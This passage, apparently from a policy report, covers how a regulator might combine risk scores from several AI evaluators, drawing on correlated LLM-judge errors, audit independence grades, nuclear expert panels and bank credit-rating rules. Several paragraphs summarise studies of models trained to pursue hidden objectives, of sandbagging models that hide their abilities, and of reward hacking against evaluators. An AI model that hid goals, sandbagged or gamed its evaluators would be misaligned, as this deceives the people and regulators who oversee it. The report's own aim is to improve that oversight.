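|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.6 | 2 |

The formula also supplies weights for the log-odds pool. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives each calibrated independent expert full weight and counts any number of perfectly correlated experts as one. If the errors in the evidence follow a normal distribution, the correct weight on each score's movement from the prior is 1 ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. Suppose the prior is 10% and nine evaluators each report 30%. The combined score is 30% if their evidence is identical, 68% if the correlation is 0.391, and 99.995% if their evidence is independent. Kohli measured verdicts, not risk scores, so the 68% is only an illustration, but it shows how badly a regulator could err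 by multiplying the odds from nine AI evaluators as if they were independent.

### Larger panels, newer models and people

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 judges on the same three kinds of language question that Kohli used. By the formula above, the panel was still worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes. They also measured how closely the panel reproduced human disagreement. If 60 of 100 people choose one label and 40 another, a good panel should split its votes about the same way. The 32 judges came as close to the human split as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, depending on the task. Li and colleagues project that even an unlimited number of similar judges would match no more than four people.

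Choosing judges for their differences helped somewhat. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two with less accurate judges whose errors were less similar to those of the other judges. The panel's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Errors were more similar between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. A regulator who switches to more accurate AI evaluators may therefore see fewer errors, but the evaluators may have a larger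 share of those errors in common.

The correlation between evaluators' errors on dangerous models affects how often they miss a danger together, and the correlation on safe models affects how often they raise a false alarm together. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured the two separately, using 174,384 verdicts in which 28 models approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions and computer programs. For openly available models from different families, the average correlations were nearly equal, at 0.58 for good cases and 0.60 for bad ones, but the two could differ for individual pairs. Repeated verdicts from one model on the same question were almost identical.

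These correlations are higher than Kohli's because they compare the judges' underlying assessments, before each judge gives a yes or a no. For two judges who are each right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.60 on this scale is about 0.37 on Kohli's, so the two studies agree fairly well. In Li and Hai's simplest model, a majority vote among any number of such judges would be wrong at least 14% of the time.

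There is less evidence on human evaluators, but it suggests that they share errors too. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the AI panel. That estimate draws new annotators at random for every item, so it leaves out any habits that particular people share across items. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a single radiologist found 63.9% of cancers on average, and adding a second reader and a discussion between the two raised this to 68.6%. If the two readers' misses had been unrelated, and every cancer that either one suspected had counted as found, they would have found 87%. Part of the shortfall may come from cancers that nobody could have seen on the images. Knight and Leveson reported in 1986 that 27 computer programs, written separately to one specification, also failed together far more often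 than they would have if their failures were independent.

### Shared blind spots

The effective number describes how reliable an average is, but a regulator may be more worried that every evaluator will miss the same danger. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies a model that engineers use for backup systems. In this model, all reviewers of one kind share a blind spot and miss every fault in it. Each reviewer misses any other fault with a fixed probability, independently of the rest.

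Suppose that 5% of faults lie in the shared blind spot and that a reviewer misses 20% of the others. The share that escapes is then:

One reviewer: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 24%

Three reviewers: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20³ = 5.8%

Adding more reviewers of this kind can never bring the combined miss rate below 5%. Two reviewers with unrelated errors, who each miss 24%, would also let through 5.8% (0.24² ≈ 0.058). So after the first reviewer, adding one of a different kind lowers the miss rate as much as adding two more of the same kind.

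The correlation between any two reviewers in this example is only 0.17, so a large panel would have an effective number of almost six independent reviewers. A regulator who looked only at that number would miss the 5% floor.

Correlations between pairs cannot reveal the floor in general. Suppose three evaluators each miss 20 of 100 dangerous models, and every pair has 8 misses in common. The correlation is 0.25 and the effective number is two, but the misses could be distributed in either of these ways:

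| Evaluators who miss the model | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 56 |
| One | 12 | 36 |
| Two | 24 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 8 |

A regulator who restricts every model that at least one evaluator flags catches all the dangerous models in case A and misses 8 in case B. With majority voting, the panel misses more dangerous models in case A (24) than in case B (8).

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often every model on a panel is wrong at once, and measured this rate for 67 language models. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Because there were so few joint failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4 times the prediction.

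The rate also depended on the form of the question. Chen asked models 79 graduate-level science questions in two forms. When the questions were multiple-choice, at least one model answered each correctly. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on ten questions. An evaluator looking for dangerous behaviour isn't given four options, so multiple-choice tests may make a panel look safer than it is.

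Ghanem and Al-Bander found the same limit when they applied their model to Kohli's panel. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and nine reviewers count as two, the shared blind spot could contain as many as 4.6% of all faults. But those two figures also fit a model in which faults differ in difficulty and none is certain to be missed by every reviewer. In that model, all nine reviewers would miss the same 0.9% of faults, and a larger panel would miss fewer still. A researcher would need results from panels of at least three reviewers to tell the two models apart.

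### Grading independence by its weakest part

A regulator who cannot measure a blind spot can still ask what might cause one. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three questions:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What does the auditor's AI share with the audited system? | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | The same model and tools | The system itself |
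| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | The operator or the model's provider |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited organisation pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only before it commits the record |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No trained component | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

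The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three because, Ghanem and Al-Bander argue, one weakness is enough to produce an undeserved good report. A captured auditor will sign anything, an auditor that uses the same model will tend to miss what that model misses, and false records can support any conclusion. An audit therefore gets 0 if the regulator appoints the auditor but the auditor runs the developer's own model on the system's account of itself. METR's November assessment would probably get no more than 1 for evidence, since it relied mostly on records that Anthropic controlled.

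To test this rule, they assigned a detection rate to each grade and calculated how well all 64 combinations of grades would work against four kinds of fault. These are results of a model, and its main inputs are assumptions and not field data. For each combination, they took the share of faults that the audit would catch and report in the kind it handles worst. They then checked how often five rules gave an audit more or less credit than this share justified:

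| Rule | Too much credit | Too little credit |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest grade | 27% | 23% |
| Average grade | 92% | 5% |
| Weighted sum of the grades | 91% | – |
| Product of the grades | 16% | 34% |
| Credit only for three 3s | 0% | 36% |

Averaging is clearly a poor choice here because it lets a good grade make up for a fatal weakness. The case for using the lowest grade rather than the product is less clear, since the product less often gives too much credit and ranks the audits slightly better. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the lowest grade partly because it is easy to understand.

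Audits with the same lowest grade can also differ widely. Under the model's assumptions, audits with an overall grade of 1 catch from 0% to 52% of the faults they handle worst. An internal team that uses a different model and tamper-proof records catches 52%, while an outside firm that uses the developer's model family catches only 9%, even with tamper-proof records. A regulator should therefore ask for all three grades. The grades measure independence, not danger, so they can help the regulator decide how much weight to give a risk score, but they cannot replace the score.

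### Whether better weights can help

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, tested six rules for combining five judges' scores. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and each rule picked the answer with the highest combined score. For 44 of the 120 problems set aside for the final test, at least one of the 32 answers was correct.

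| Rule | Correct answers picked | Share of the 120 problems (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 | 7.5% (3.3% to 12.5%) |
| CARE, which models shared errors | 11 | 9.2% (4.2% to 14.2%) |
| Plain average | 12 | 10.0% (5.0% to 15.8%) |
| Lowest score | 13 | 10.8% (5.8% to 16.7%) |
| Average with a penalty for disagreement | 13 | 10.8% (5.8% to 16.7%) |
| Weights based on error correlations | 13 | 10.8% (5.8% to 16.7%) |

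No rule clearly beat the plain average. The weighted rules differed from it by +0.8 percentage points (interval −1.7 to 4.2), and the best single judge by −2.5 (−6.7 to 0.8). These differences amount to between one and three problems, so a modest advantage could easily have gone undetected. Having several judges did help, since the average of all five picked a correct answer 2.8 points more often than a single judge typically did (0.3 to 5.8).

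Kohli reached a similar result with more questions. Weighting the nine judges by their accuracy raised the majority's score from 72.0% to 72.2%. Weights based on the correlations raised the score from 92.7% to 94.1% on one set of questions but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on another.

A regulator may gain more by changing how many flags it requires before it acts. Li and Hai chose this number for each panel according to how serious each of the two kinds of mistake was. Even when they treated the errors as independent, the average loss was 13% lower than with majority voting. Taking the correlations into account reduced it by another 3%.

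### When nobody knows the truth

All these measurements depend on an answer key. Five evaluators might each estimate that 40% of attacks on a model succeed when the true figure is 40%, or when it is 60% and they are all 20 points too low. Afrin and Shihab proved that scores alone can never reveal an error that all the judges share. Disagreement among judges shows only the part of their errors that averaging reduces anyway.

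Mistakes in the answer key also distort the measurement by making every judge who answered correctly appear to err together. In 22 of the 51 cases where all nine of Kohli's judges failed, fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen the "correct" label. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by a different kind of model. Three language-model judges repeated those errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, against about 121 expected, possibly because the labels did not follow the written criteria. But doubtful labels cannot explain most of Kohli's result, because the nine judges counted as only 2.67 independent judges even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

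Rare and severe dangers are the hardest case, because a regulator has few confirmed examples to test evaluators on. Suppose it has 50 models known to be dangerous, and at least one evaluator on the panel catches each of them. At 95% confidence, the panel could still miss up to 5.8% of such models. To bring that limit below 1%, the regulator would need about 300 dangerous models, again with none missed. Li and Hai could not estimate correlations for judges that approve or reject nearly everything, and a competent evaluator will clear nearly every model if dangerous ones are rare.

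A regulator can create more cases by planting dangers, much as the expert panels in the next section are given test questions with known answers. But evaluators may share a blind spot for the dangers nobody thought to plant.

The correlation between evaluators' errors might be lower on severe risks than on ordinary questions if evaluators investigate severe risks with more varied methods, and higher if they all depend on the same few tests or on the developer's files. The nine scores of 30% combine to 92% if the correlation is 0.2 and to 41% if it is 0.7. A regulator who cannot narrow that range may have to fall back on the worst-case rules for unknown correlation.

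## Weighting evaluators by track record: expert panels in nuclear regulation

American nuclear regulators had to combine conflicting expert estimates long before anyone tested AI systems for danger. Large earthquakes are so rare east of the Rocky Mountains that regulators cannot determine from past records how often one will shake a reactor site hard enough to damage it. They rely on specialists' judgement instead. The specialists study much the same records, yet their estimates can differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

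### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

In the 1980s, two groups estimated the earthquake hazard at reactor sites in the central and eastern United States. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) worked for the power industry. The National Research Council later reviewed the dispute and reported that both studies ranked the sites in about the same order, but that Livermore's mean estimates of the yearly probability of strong shaking were consistently much higher. Regulators use that probability to judge whether earthquakes seriously threaten a plant, so they could not ignore the gap.

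A mean gives the most weight to the largest numbers. Suppose four experts put the yearly probability of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000:

| Rule | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Mean of all five | 1 in 4,800 |
| Log-odds pool with equal weights | 1 in 40,000 |
| Median | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mean without the fifth expert | 1 in 100,000 |

The fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96% of the mean. An extremely low estimate has almost no influence. If the fifth expert had said 1 in 10 million, the mean would have been 1 in 125,000.

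The Department of Energy (1992) had to set a standard for its own sites while the dispute was still open. Its working group found that the two studies shared some experts and much of their input, and differed mainly in how they treated uncertainty. Livermore had used five ground-motion experts, and the fifth's model caused enough concern that analysts also compared the results without it. EPRI had chosen three ground-motion models after a workshop, a choice that may have understated the uncertainty. The working group replaced the two studies' means with a substitute built from the medians and 85th percentiles, which depend less on one extreme expert.

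The high mean could have been right. A regulator who thinks each of the five experts in the example is equally likely to be right should use 1 in 4,800, and dropping the fifth would hide most of the danger. But Livermore's researchers later found that the gap came from the way the studies had elicited the experts' judgements. No formula for combining the original numbers could have corrected for this. According to the National Research Council, the correction reduced the difference between the means from orders of magnitude to small factors.

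### Why the 1997 committee preferred an integrator

The commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to advise on future studies. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concluded that results differed because of procedures, not earthquake science. The committee therefore wrote mainly about how to question experts and combine their answers.

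The committee accepted that a mathematical formula is transparent and easy to check, but thought existing formulas left out too much. It also thought equal weights suit only a panel whose experts are equally credible and either completely independent, which it considered virtually impossible, or equally dependent on one another. Its solution was to make the experts equally dependent by showing every expert all the data and models. Averaging then makes sense, because the experts differ only in their interpretations.

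For the hardest questions, the committee put one person or a small team in charge as "technical facilitator/integrator". This integrator arranges debates in which each expert has to evaluate every serious model, including rival ones. The experts first give their own estimates and then estimate what the whole technical community would say if it had seen the same evidence. The integrator combines these answers, explains the result to the panel and outside reviewers, and takes responsibility for it. The committee found that in some earlier studies, so many people had shared responsibility that no one was clearly accountable for the result.

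The integrator aims for equal weights but may depart from them. The committee recalled an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity, XII on the Mercalli scale, would occur throughout a whole region. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give that expert's view a weight of 1/5. If the expert concedes that only one specialist in a hundred would agree, the integrator can reduce the weight to 1/100. In the example above, this reduction would lower the mean from 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 50,000.

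The community's opinion can be wrong, and a lone expert may have noticed what everyone else missed. The committee partly guarded against dismissing such an expert by treating experts with unusual views as outliers only if they also could not support those views with solid data or reasoning. A regulator who sees only risk scores cannot apply that test. If one evaluator reports 60% and the others report 1%, the regulator cannot tell from the scores whether that evaluator misread a result or found a dangerous capability.

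The committee warned that one forceful member can dominate a panel's discussion and that an apparent consensus can hide real disagreement, so it did not ask experts to agree on the science. Experts at its workshops disagreed about which single ground-motion model was best, but gave very similar weights when asked to divide them among several models.

The current guidance is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, from October 2018. It keeps the committee's four levels of study but gives more attention to Level 3, in which a technical team questions outside specialists at workshops and does the integration itself. At Level 4, a panel of experts makes separate assessments. A review panel follows the work as it proceeds. The goal has changed slightly, from representing the views of the informed technical community, as the 1997 committee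 wanted, to representing the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The new wording seems to put more weight on whether a view is defensible than on how many people hold it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains that after the Fukushima accident, plant operators compared estimates of ground motion, based partly on Level 3 studies, with the motion each plant was designed for. The comparison determined which plants needed new risk evaluations.

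An AI regulator could copy the procedure only if someone is allowed to see all the evaluators' evidence. That could be a government institute bound by confidentiality, which would publish its conclusion and reasons but not the test material. The result would then depend heavily on the institute's judgement, and, as with judgements about earthquake risk, it is unlikely that we could check it against actual disasters any time soon.

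### Cooke's test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, proposed a more mechanical method in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Budnitz and colleagues drew on the book but did not adopt its weights. In Cooke's "classical model", experts answer both the questions of interest and test questions from their field. The analyst knows the test answers, or will soon, but the experts do not.

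For each question, an expert estimates three numbers that the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true values should fall in the first interval, 45% in each of the two middle ones, and 5% in the last.

The calibration score measures how well the observed shares fit these expected shares. If s is the observed share in an interval and p the expected share, the mismatch is

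I = sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s/p)

With N questions, the score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2 × N × I. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do as badly or worse through bad luck.

Suppose an expert answers ten questions and the true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 times in the four intervals:

I = 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.139 − 0.094 = 0.044

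2 × 10 × I = 0.89, which gives a score of 0.83

Another expert gives ranges that are much too narrow, and the counts are 4, 1, 1 and 4:

I = 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.05) + 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.45) = 1.664 − 0.301 = 1.363

2 × 10 × I = 27.3, which gives a score of about 0.000005

| Counts in the four intervals | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 |
| 1, 9, 0, 0 | 0.003 |
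| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 |

With ten questions, 0.83 is the highest possible score. The expert in the fourth row has set the middle number too high every time.

Calibration alone would reward vague answers, so Cooke multiplies it by an information score. This measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a flat one over the whole plausible range. On a scale from 0 to 100, the answers 20, 50 and 80 have an information score of 0.23, and 40, 50 and 60 have a score of 1.15. An expert whose calibration falls below a cut-off, such as 0.05, gets no weight. For three experts whose answers usually look like these, the weights are:

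| Counts | Typical answers | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 20, 50, 80 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 62% |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 40, 50, 60 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 38% |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 40, 50, 60 | 0.000005 | 1.15 | 0.000006 | 0% |

The experts' information scores here differ by a factor of five, but their calibration scores differ by a factor of more than 100,000, so an overconfident expert cannot make up for poor calibration by giving precise answers. The combined forecast is a weighted average of the experts' distributions, called a linear pool.

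Cooke's formula scores each expert separately, so the weights do not account for overlap in the experts' evidence. If two of three equally good experts rely on the same file, the view based on that file gets two thirds of the weight. The test answers could reveal some of this overlap, since they show whether two experts err on the same questions, but the formula does not make that comparison.

### Tests against equal weights

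Weights based on a set of questions will usually look good on those same questions, so a fair test has to use others. Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. They set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and checked the combined forecast on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split.

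Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies when tested on questions that had not been used to set them. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would happen fewer than one time in a thousand. When Colson and Cooke used all the questions both to set and to check the weights, Cooke's weights won in all but one study, so testing on new questions removed part of their advantage.

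The score in these comparisons was calibration times information, the same product that Cooke uses to set the weights. On new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about 75% as high. They had the higher combined score because they were narrower. A regulator worried about extreme outcomes might reasonably prefer the wider, better-calibrated forecasts that equal weights produced.

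An earlier test was less favourable to Cooke's weights. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time in 14 studies and reported in 2008 that Cooke's weights did better in nine. That could easily be luck, since one of two equally good methods would do better in nine or more studies about one time in five. Cooke objected that leaving out a question raises the weight of experts who answered it badly, and the combined forecast is then tested on that same question.

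The score also depends too much on the number of questions. With a cut-off of 0.05, an expert with counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2 on ten questions scores 0.10 and stays on the panel. With twenty questions and counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, the shares are the same, but the score is 0.006 and the expert would be excluded. The score measures the strength of the evidence against perfect calibration, which grows with the number of questions even when the size of the error does not. Analysts therefore have to compare experts on the same number of questions.

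The most serious doubt for an AI regulator is whether skill on the test questions carries over to the real ones. Someone who accurately predicts how many attacks will get past a safeguard may be no better than others at judging whether a model would help cause a catastrophe.

### What calibration reveals without known outcomes

Cooke's method requires known answers, but a regulator can learn something from calibrated evaluators even if it never learns which models were dangerous. In the earlier example from Guo, Li and Mu, the first evaluator scores three groups of 100 AI models at 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, and the second scores them at 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Because both evaluators are calibrated, the regulator can work out from the scores alone that the true shares of dangerous models are 2/3, 0 and 2/3.

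Suppose the regulator restricts a model whenever its risk exceeds one half:

| Evidence used | Groups restricted | Safe models restricted | Dangerous models allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | Third | 33 | 67 |
| Second evaluator | First | 33 | 67 |
| Both | First and third | 67 | 0 |

Using both evaluators reduces the mistakes from 100 to 67 and catches every dangerous model. Neither evaluator's score alone can separate the safe middle group from one of the risky groups. Weighting the evaluators by their track record would not help, because they are equally good and their average score for the risky groups is one half.

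Scores often leave several possibilities open, but Guo, Li and Mu prove that a regulator can gradually learn from the scores alone which rule has the best guaranteed payoff, provided the combinations of scores keep coming from the same distribution. This condition is hard to meet for AI, because this year's models may differ greatly from last year's. The number of combinations also grows quickly with each added evaluator. If each evaluator can give ten possible scores, two can produce 100 combinations and nine can produce a billion.

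If each evaluator's scores are miscalibrated by at most five percentage points, the guaranteed payoff per model falls below that of the best single evaluator by at most a fifth of the largest payoff or loss that one model can cause. The regulator still needs known outcomes to check that the errors are that small.

### Building one evaluator that ranks above another

A regulator may want to keep the judgement of an evaluator it trusts and add what the others know. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) shows how to build a calibrated combined evaluator that is at least as useful as a chosen evaluator for every decision, which means it ranks at least as high in the Blackwell order. The combined evaluator ranks strictly higher whenever the available information allows.

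Suppose there are three equally common types of AI model:

| Type | First evaluator | Second evaluator | Combined evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% | 70% |

Only type 1 gets 10% from the second evaluator, so its true risk is 10%. The first evaluator gives types 1 and 2 the same score of 30%, which must be their average risk, so the risk of type 2 is 50%. The risk of type 3 is the first evaluator's score for it. Without observing any outcomes, the regulator now has a combined evaluator that ranks above both originals.

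The regulator can use the method without knowing the risk of any type, but it must know how common each type is and how often each evaluator gives each score to models of that type. Tang and Zhang have in mind a hospital with years of patient records and several doctors' judgements. An AI regulator could get similar data by running automated evaluators on a large collection of models, but it could hardly get enough from a human organisation that assesses a few models a year.

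The problem also becomes much harder if the combined evaluator may not use chance. Suppose one evaluator always reports the average risk of 30%. The other always gives type 1 a score of 10% and type 3 a score of 50%, but gives type 2 either score with equal probability, perhaps because its test is noisy. A combined evaluator that may use chance can copy the second evaluator, but one that may not has to group type 2 with either type 1 or type 3. Given these scores, the risk of type 2 could be anything from 0% to 30%, so the average risk of types 1 and 2 could be anywhere from 7.5% to 15%, and no single score for the pair is certain to be calibrated.

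With many types, the regulator has to search for groups whose average risk the scores determine. Tang and Zhang prove that this is as hard as finding numbers in a list that add up exactly to a given total. The problem is NP-hard even with only two evaluators, one of which always reports the average, so no efficient method exists for all cases unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. If the combined evaluator may randomize, it can split a type between groups in any proportion, and an efficient algorithm finds a solution. But two identical models could then receive different scores, which a regulator might find hard to justify to their developers.

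### Known answers for AI evaluators

A regulator could test evaluators on models with planted faults. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by the UK's AI Security Institute and others, a team examined five models and could not reliably tell which ones had been trained to hide their abilities.

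These exercises tested auditing methods and did not set weights for combining evaluators' scores. No AI regulator appears to score evaluators in this way yet. A single planted fault would also be far too few to set weights by. Even with ten, an evaluator that finds 70% of such faults would do at least as well as one that finds 90% about 19% of the time.

The test set also has to contain models without planted faults, or an evaluator could get full marks by flagging everything. If too few models are faulty, an evaluator that clears every model would also score well. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, recalls that John Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884 were 96.6% correct, but that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct. A regulator should therefore count missed dangers and false alarms separately.

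The regulator could apply Cooke's method to quantities it will soon measure. For example, evaluators could give 5%, 50% and 95% values for the share of new attacks that will get past a safeguard, and the regulator could then run the attacks. Ten such questions would be enough to detect overconfidence as severe as that of the evaluator with counts of 4, 1, 1 and 4. The evaluators must not see the results before answering, and AI evaluators must not have trained on them.

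With enough test models, the regulator could also record how often models with each combination of scores turned out to be dangerous. That record would account for overlap in the evaluators' evidence without anyone revealing it, as long as the real models resemble the test models. But evaluators who recognise a test model might examine it more carefully than a real one, and a developer's own evaluators may know what kinds of faults people usually plant.

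### What agreement with known answers guarantees

Viola collected cases in which researchers had compared automatic evaluators with real results, including robot simulators, translation metrics, AI judges and the reward models used in training. The researchers usually report a correlation, and readers may take a high one as justification for choosing between systems by the evaluator's scores. Viola calculated the worst loss this could cause. The results also matter for a regulator who uses an AI judge to pick the safest of several models or safeguards.

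Suppose the evaluator picks the best of K candidates for each task. If its correlation with the real results is r, the correlation guarantees something only if

1 − r² < 2.92/K

A correlation of 0.9 guarantees nothing once there are 15 or more candidates. None of 51 correlations from eleven papers on robot evaluation guaranteed a success rate within five percentage points of the best choice. Even the highest, 0.995, allowed a loss of 14.4 points. In four larger datasets, 766 of 798 correlations guaranteed nothing.

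An evaluator's scores can correlate highly with real success rates because they reflect which tasks are hard, even if they don't show which candidate is better. In one of Viola's examples, two evaluators both have a correlation of about 0.954 with the real success rates of three candidates on three tasks. One picks the best candidate on two tasks and loses 6.7 points on average, while the other never picks the best and loses 20.

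A better statistic for this decision is the mean maximum rank violation. Each candidate's value on a task is the largest real gap between it and any candidate that the evaluator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, or zero if there is none. The statistic is the average of these values over all candidates and tasks. The first evaluator in the example swaps two candidates that are 20 points apart on one task. Both get a value of 20 and the other seven values are zero, so the average is 40/9, or 4.4 points. If the evaluator always has a single top choice, the loss is at most K/2 times this average, where K is the number of candidates. With three candidates, this limit is 6.7 points, which equals the actual loss in the example.

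This statistic says little about which candidate to use for all tasks together. Suppose a regulator has to approve one of two safeguards, and the evaluator estimates the share of attacks each one blocks:

| | Truly blocks, attack type 1 | Truly blocks, attack type 2 | True average | Evaluator's scores | Evaluator's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First safeguard | 90% | 30% | 60% | 90%, 60% | 75% |
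| Second safeguard | 80% | 70% | 75% | 10%, 70% | 40% |

The evaluator ranks the safeguards correctly for both types of attack, so it has no rank violations. But it recommends the first safeguard overall, even though that safeguard's block rate is 15 points lower than the second's. The regulator could have detected this by comparing the evaluator's averages with the true ones.

These guarantees describe the worst case, and actual losses are often much smaller. One simulator had a correlation of 0.785, which allowed a loss of up to 44.7 points when it was used to choose a candidate for each task, but the actual loss was only 1.2. Choosing with another simulator, which had a correlation of 0.45, lost 41.5 points, while using the candidate with the best average on every task would have lost 25.5.

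A good record may not last, either. Viola calculated a guarantee from a translation metric's rank violations in one year and checked whether it covered the metric's loss in the next. It did in 39 of 55 cases, while the looser guarantee calculated from the correlation held in 53. Viola also shows that even an evaluator with a perfect record needs about 120 randomly drawn tasks before the regulator can be 95% sure that its loss on new tasks of the same kind will stay within five points.

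Viola recommends publishing the full table of real results next to the evaluator's scores, along with the number of trials behind each result and the decision the evaluator is meant to support. A regulator could require such a table from every evaluator it tests on planted faults. The table would contain no evidence about real models, so confidentiality would be less of an obstacle. However, publishing the test models would make them useless for the next round.

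## Bank rules for conflicting credit ratings, and what AI law says so far

Banking supervisors have long combined outside evaluators' scores by a fixed formula that uses no test questions or estimates of overlap. The scores are credit ratings, which agencies such as Moody's, S&P and Fitch give borrowers on a scale from AAA (safest) to D (default). A bank or its supervisor sees the rating and the main reasons for it, but usually not the confidential accounts and forecasts the borrower showed the agency.

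### The Basel formula

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes standards that national authorities then adopt. Its rules turn each rating into a risk weight, the share of a loan that counts when a supervisor works out how much capital the bank must hold. At the basic minimum of 8%, a loan of $100 million with a weight of 50% requires $4 million of capital. The Basel Committee (2025) sets these weights for loans to companies:

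| Rating | AAA to AA− | A+ to A− | BBB+ to BBB− | BB+ to BB− | Below BB− | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk weight | 20% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 150% | 100% |

Under the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, if two ratings lead to different risk weights, "the higher risk weight will be applied". If there are three or more ratings, the bank takes the two that give the lowest risk weights and uses the higher of those two weights.

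Suppose a bank lends $100 million to a company that one agency rates A and another rates BB. The first two ratings stay the same in every row below:

| Third rating | Risk weights | Weight used | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50%, 100% | 100% | $8 million |
| A | 50%, 100%, 50% | 50% | $4 million |
| BBB | 50%, 100%, 75% | 75% | $6 million |
| B | 50%, 100%, 150% | 100% | $8 million |

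A third rating can lower the bank's capital requirement but never raise it, because adding a number to a list can't increase the second-lowest number. Going from one rating to two, however, can only raise the requirement.

The bank also has to check that the rating is sensible. If its own analysis shows more risk than the rating implies, it must use a weight at least one step higher, but it may never use a weight lower than the one the rating gives. Some countries do not let banks use ratings for this purpose. Banks there may give a weight of 65% to companies they judge to be sound, and generally 100% to the rest.

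### Rules that pick a different rating

The Eurosystem, made up of the European Central Bank (ECB) and the euro area's national central banks, lends to banks against collateral. It uses credit ratings to decide which assets to accept and how far to mark down their value. For most assets it has used the best available rating. In February 2025, after the number of accepted rating agencies had grown, the ECB (2025) announced that it would switch to the second-best rating for private sector assets in 18 months at the earliest. *ECB revises eurozone monetary policy rules amid digital euro push* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported amendments to the ECB's guidelines that apply from 30 November 2026, and this change may be among them.

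The best-rating rule still applies to bonds from governments and other public bodies in the euro area. The ECB justifies this by saying that it scrutinizes those issuers more closely.

The new rule also covers assets with a single rating, which the Eurosystem will lower by one notch. The ECB's *Eurosystem credit assessment framework (ECAF)* sets the usual minimum at BBB−. A bond whose only rating is BBB− would therefore no longer qualify, while one with two BBB− ratings would. An AI regulator could similarly lower a favourable score that comes from only one evaluator, which would give developers a reason to bring in a second.

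US insurance regulators use ratings to set capital requirements for the bonds that insurers hold. Under the rules of their national association, the NAIC, an insurer has long used the lower of two ratings and the second-lowest of three or more. The Basel rules give the same result for two or three ratings, but with four or more they use the second-highest.

The difference grows with the number of ratings. Suppose each agency's estimate of the risk is right on average, with normally distributed errors that are unrelated to the other agencies' errors. The table shows each rule's average error, in standard deviations of one agency's error. A minus sign means the rule understates the risk.

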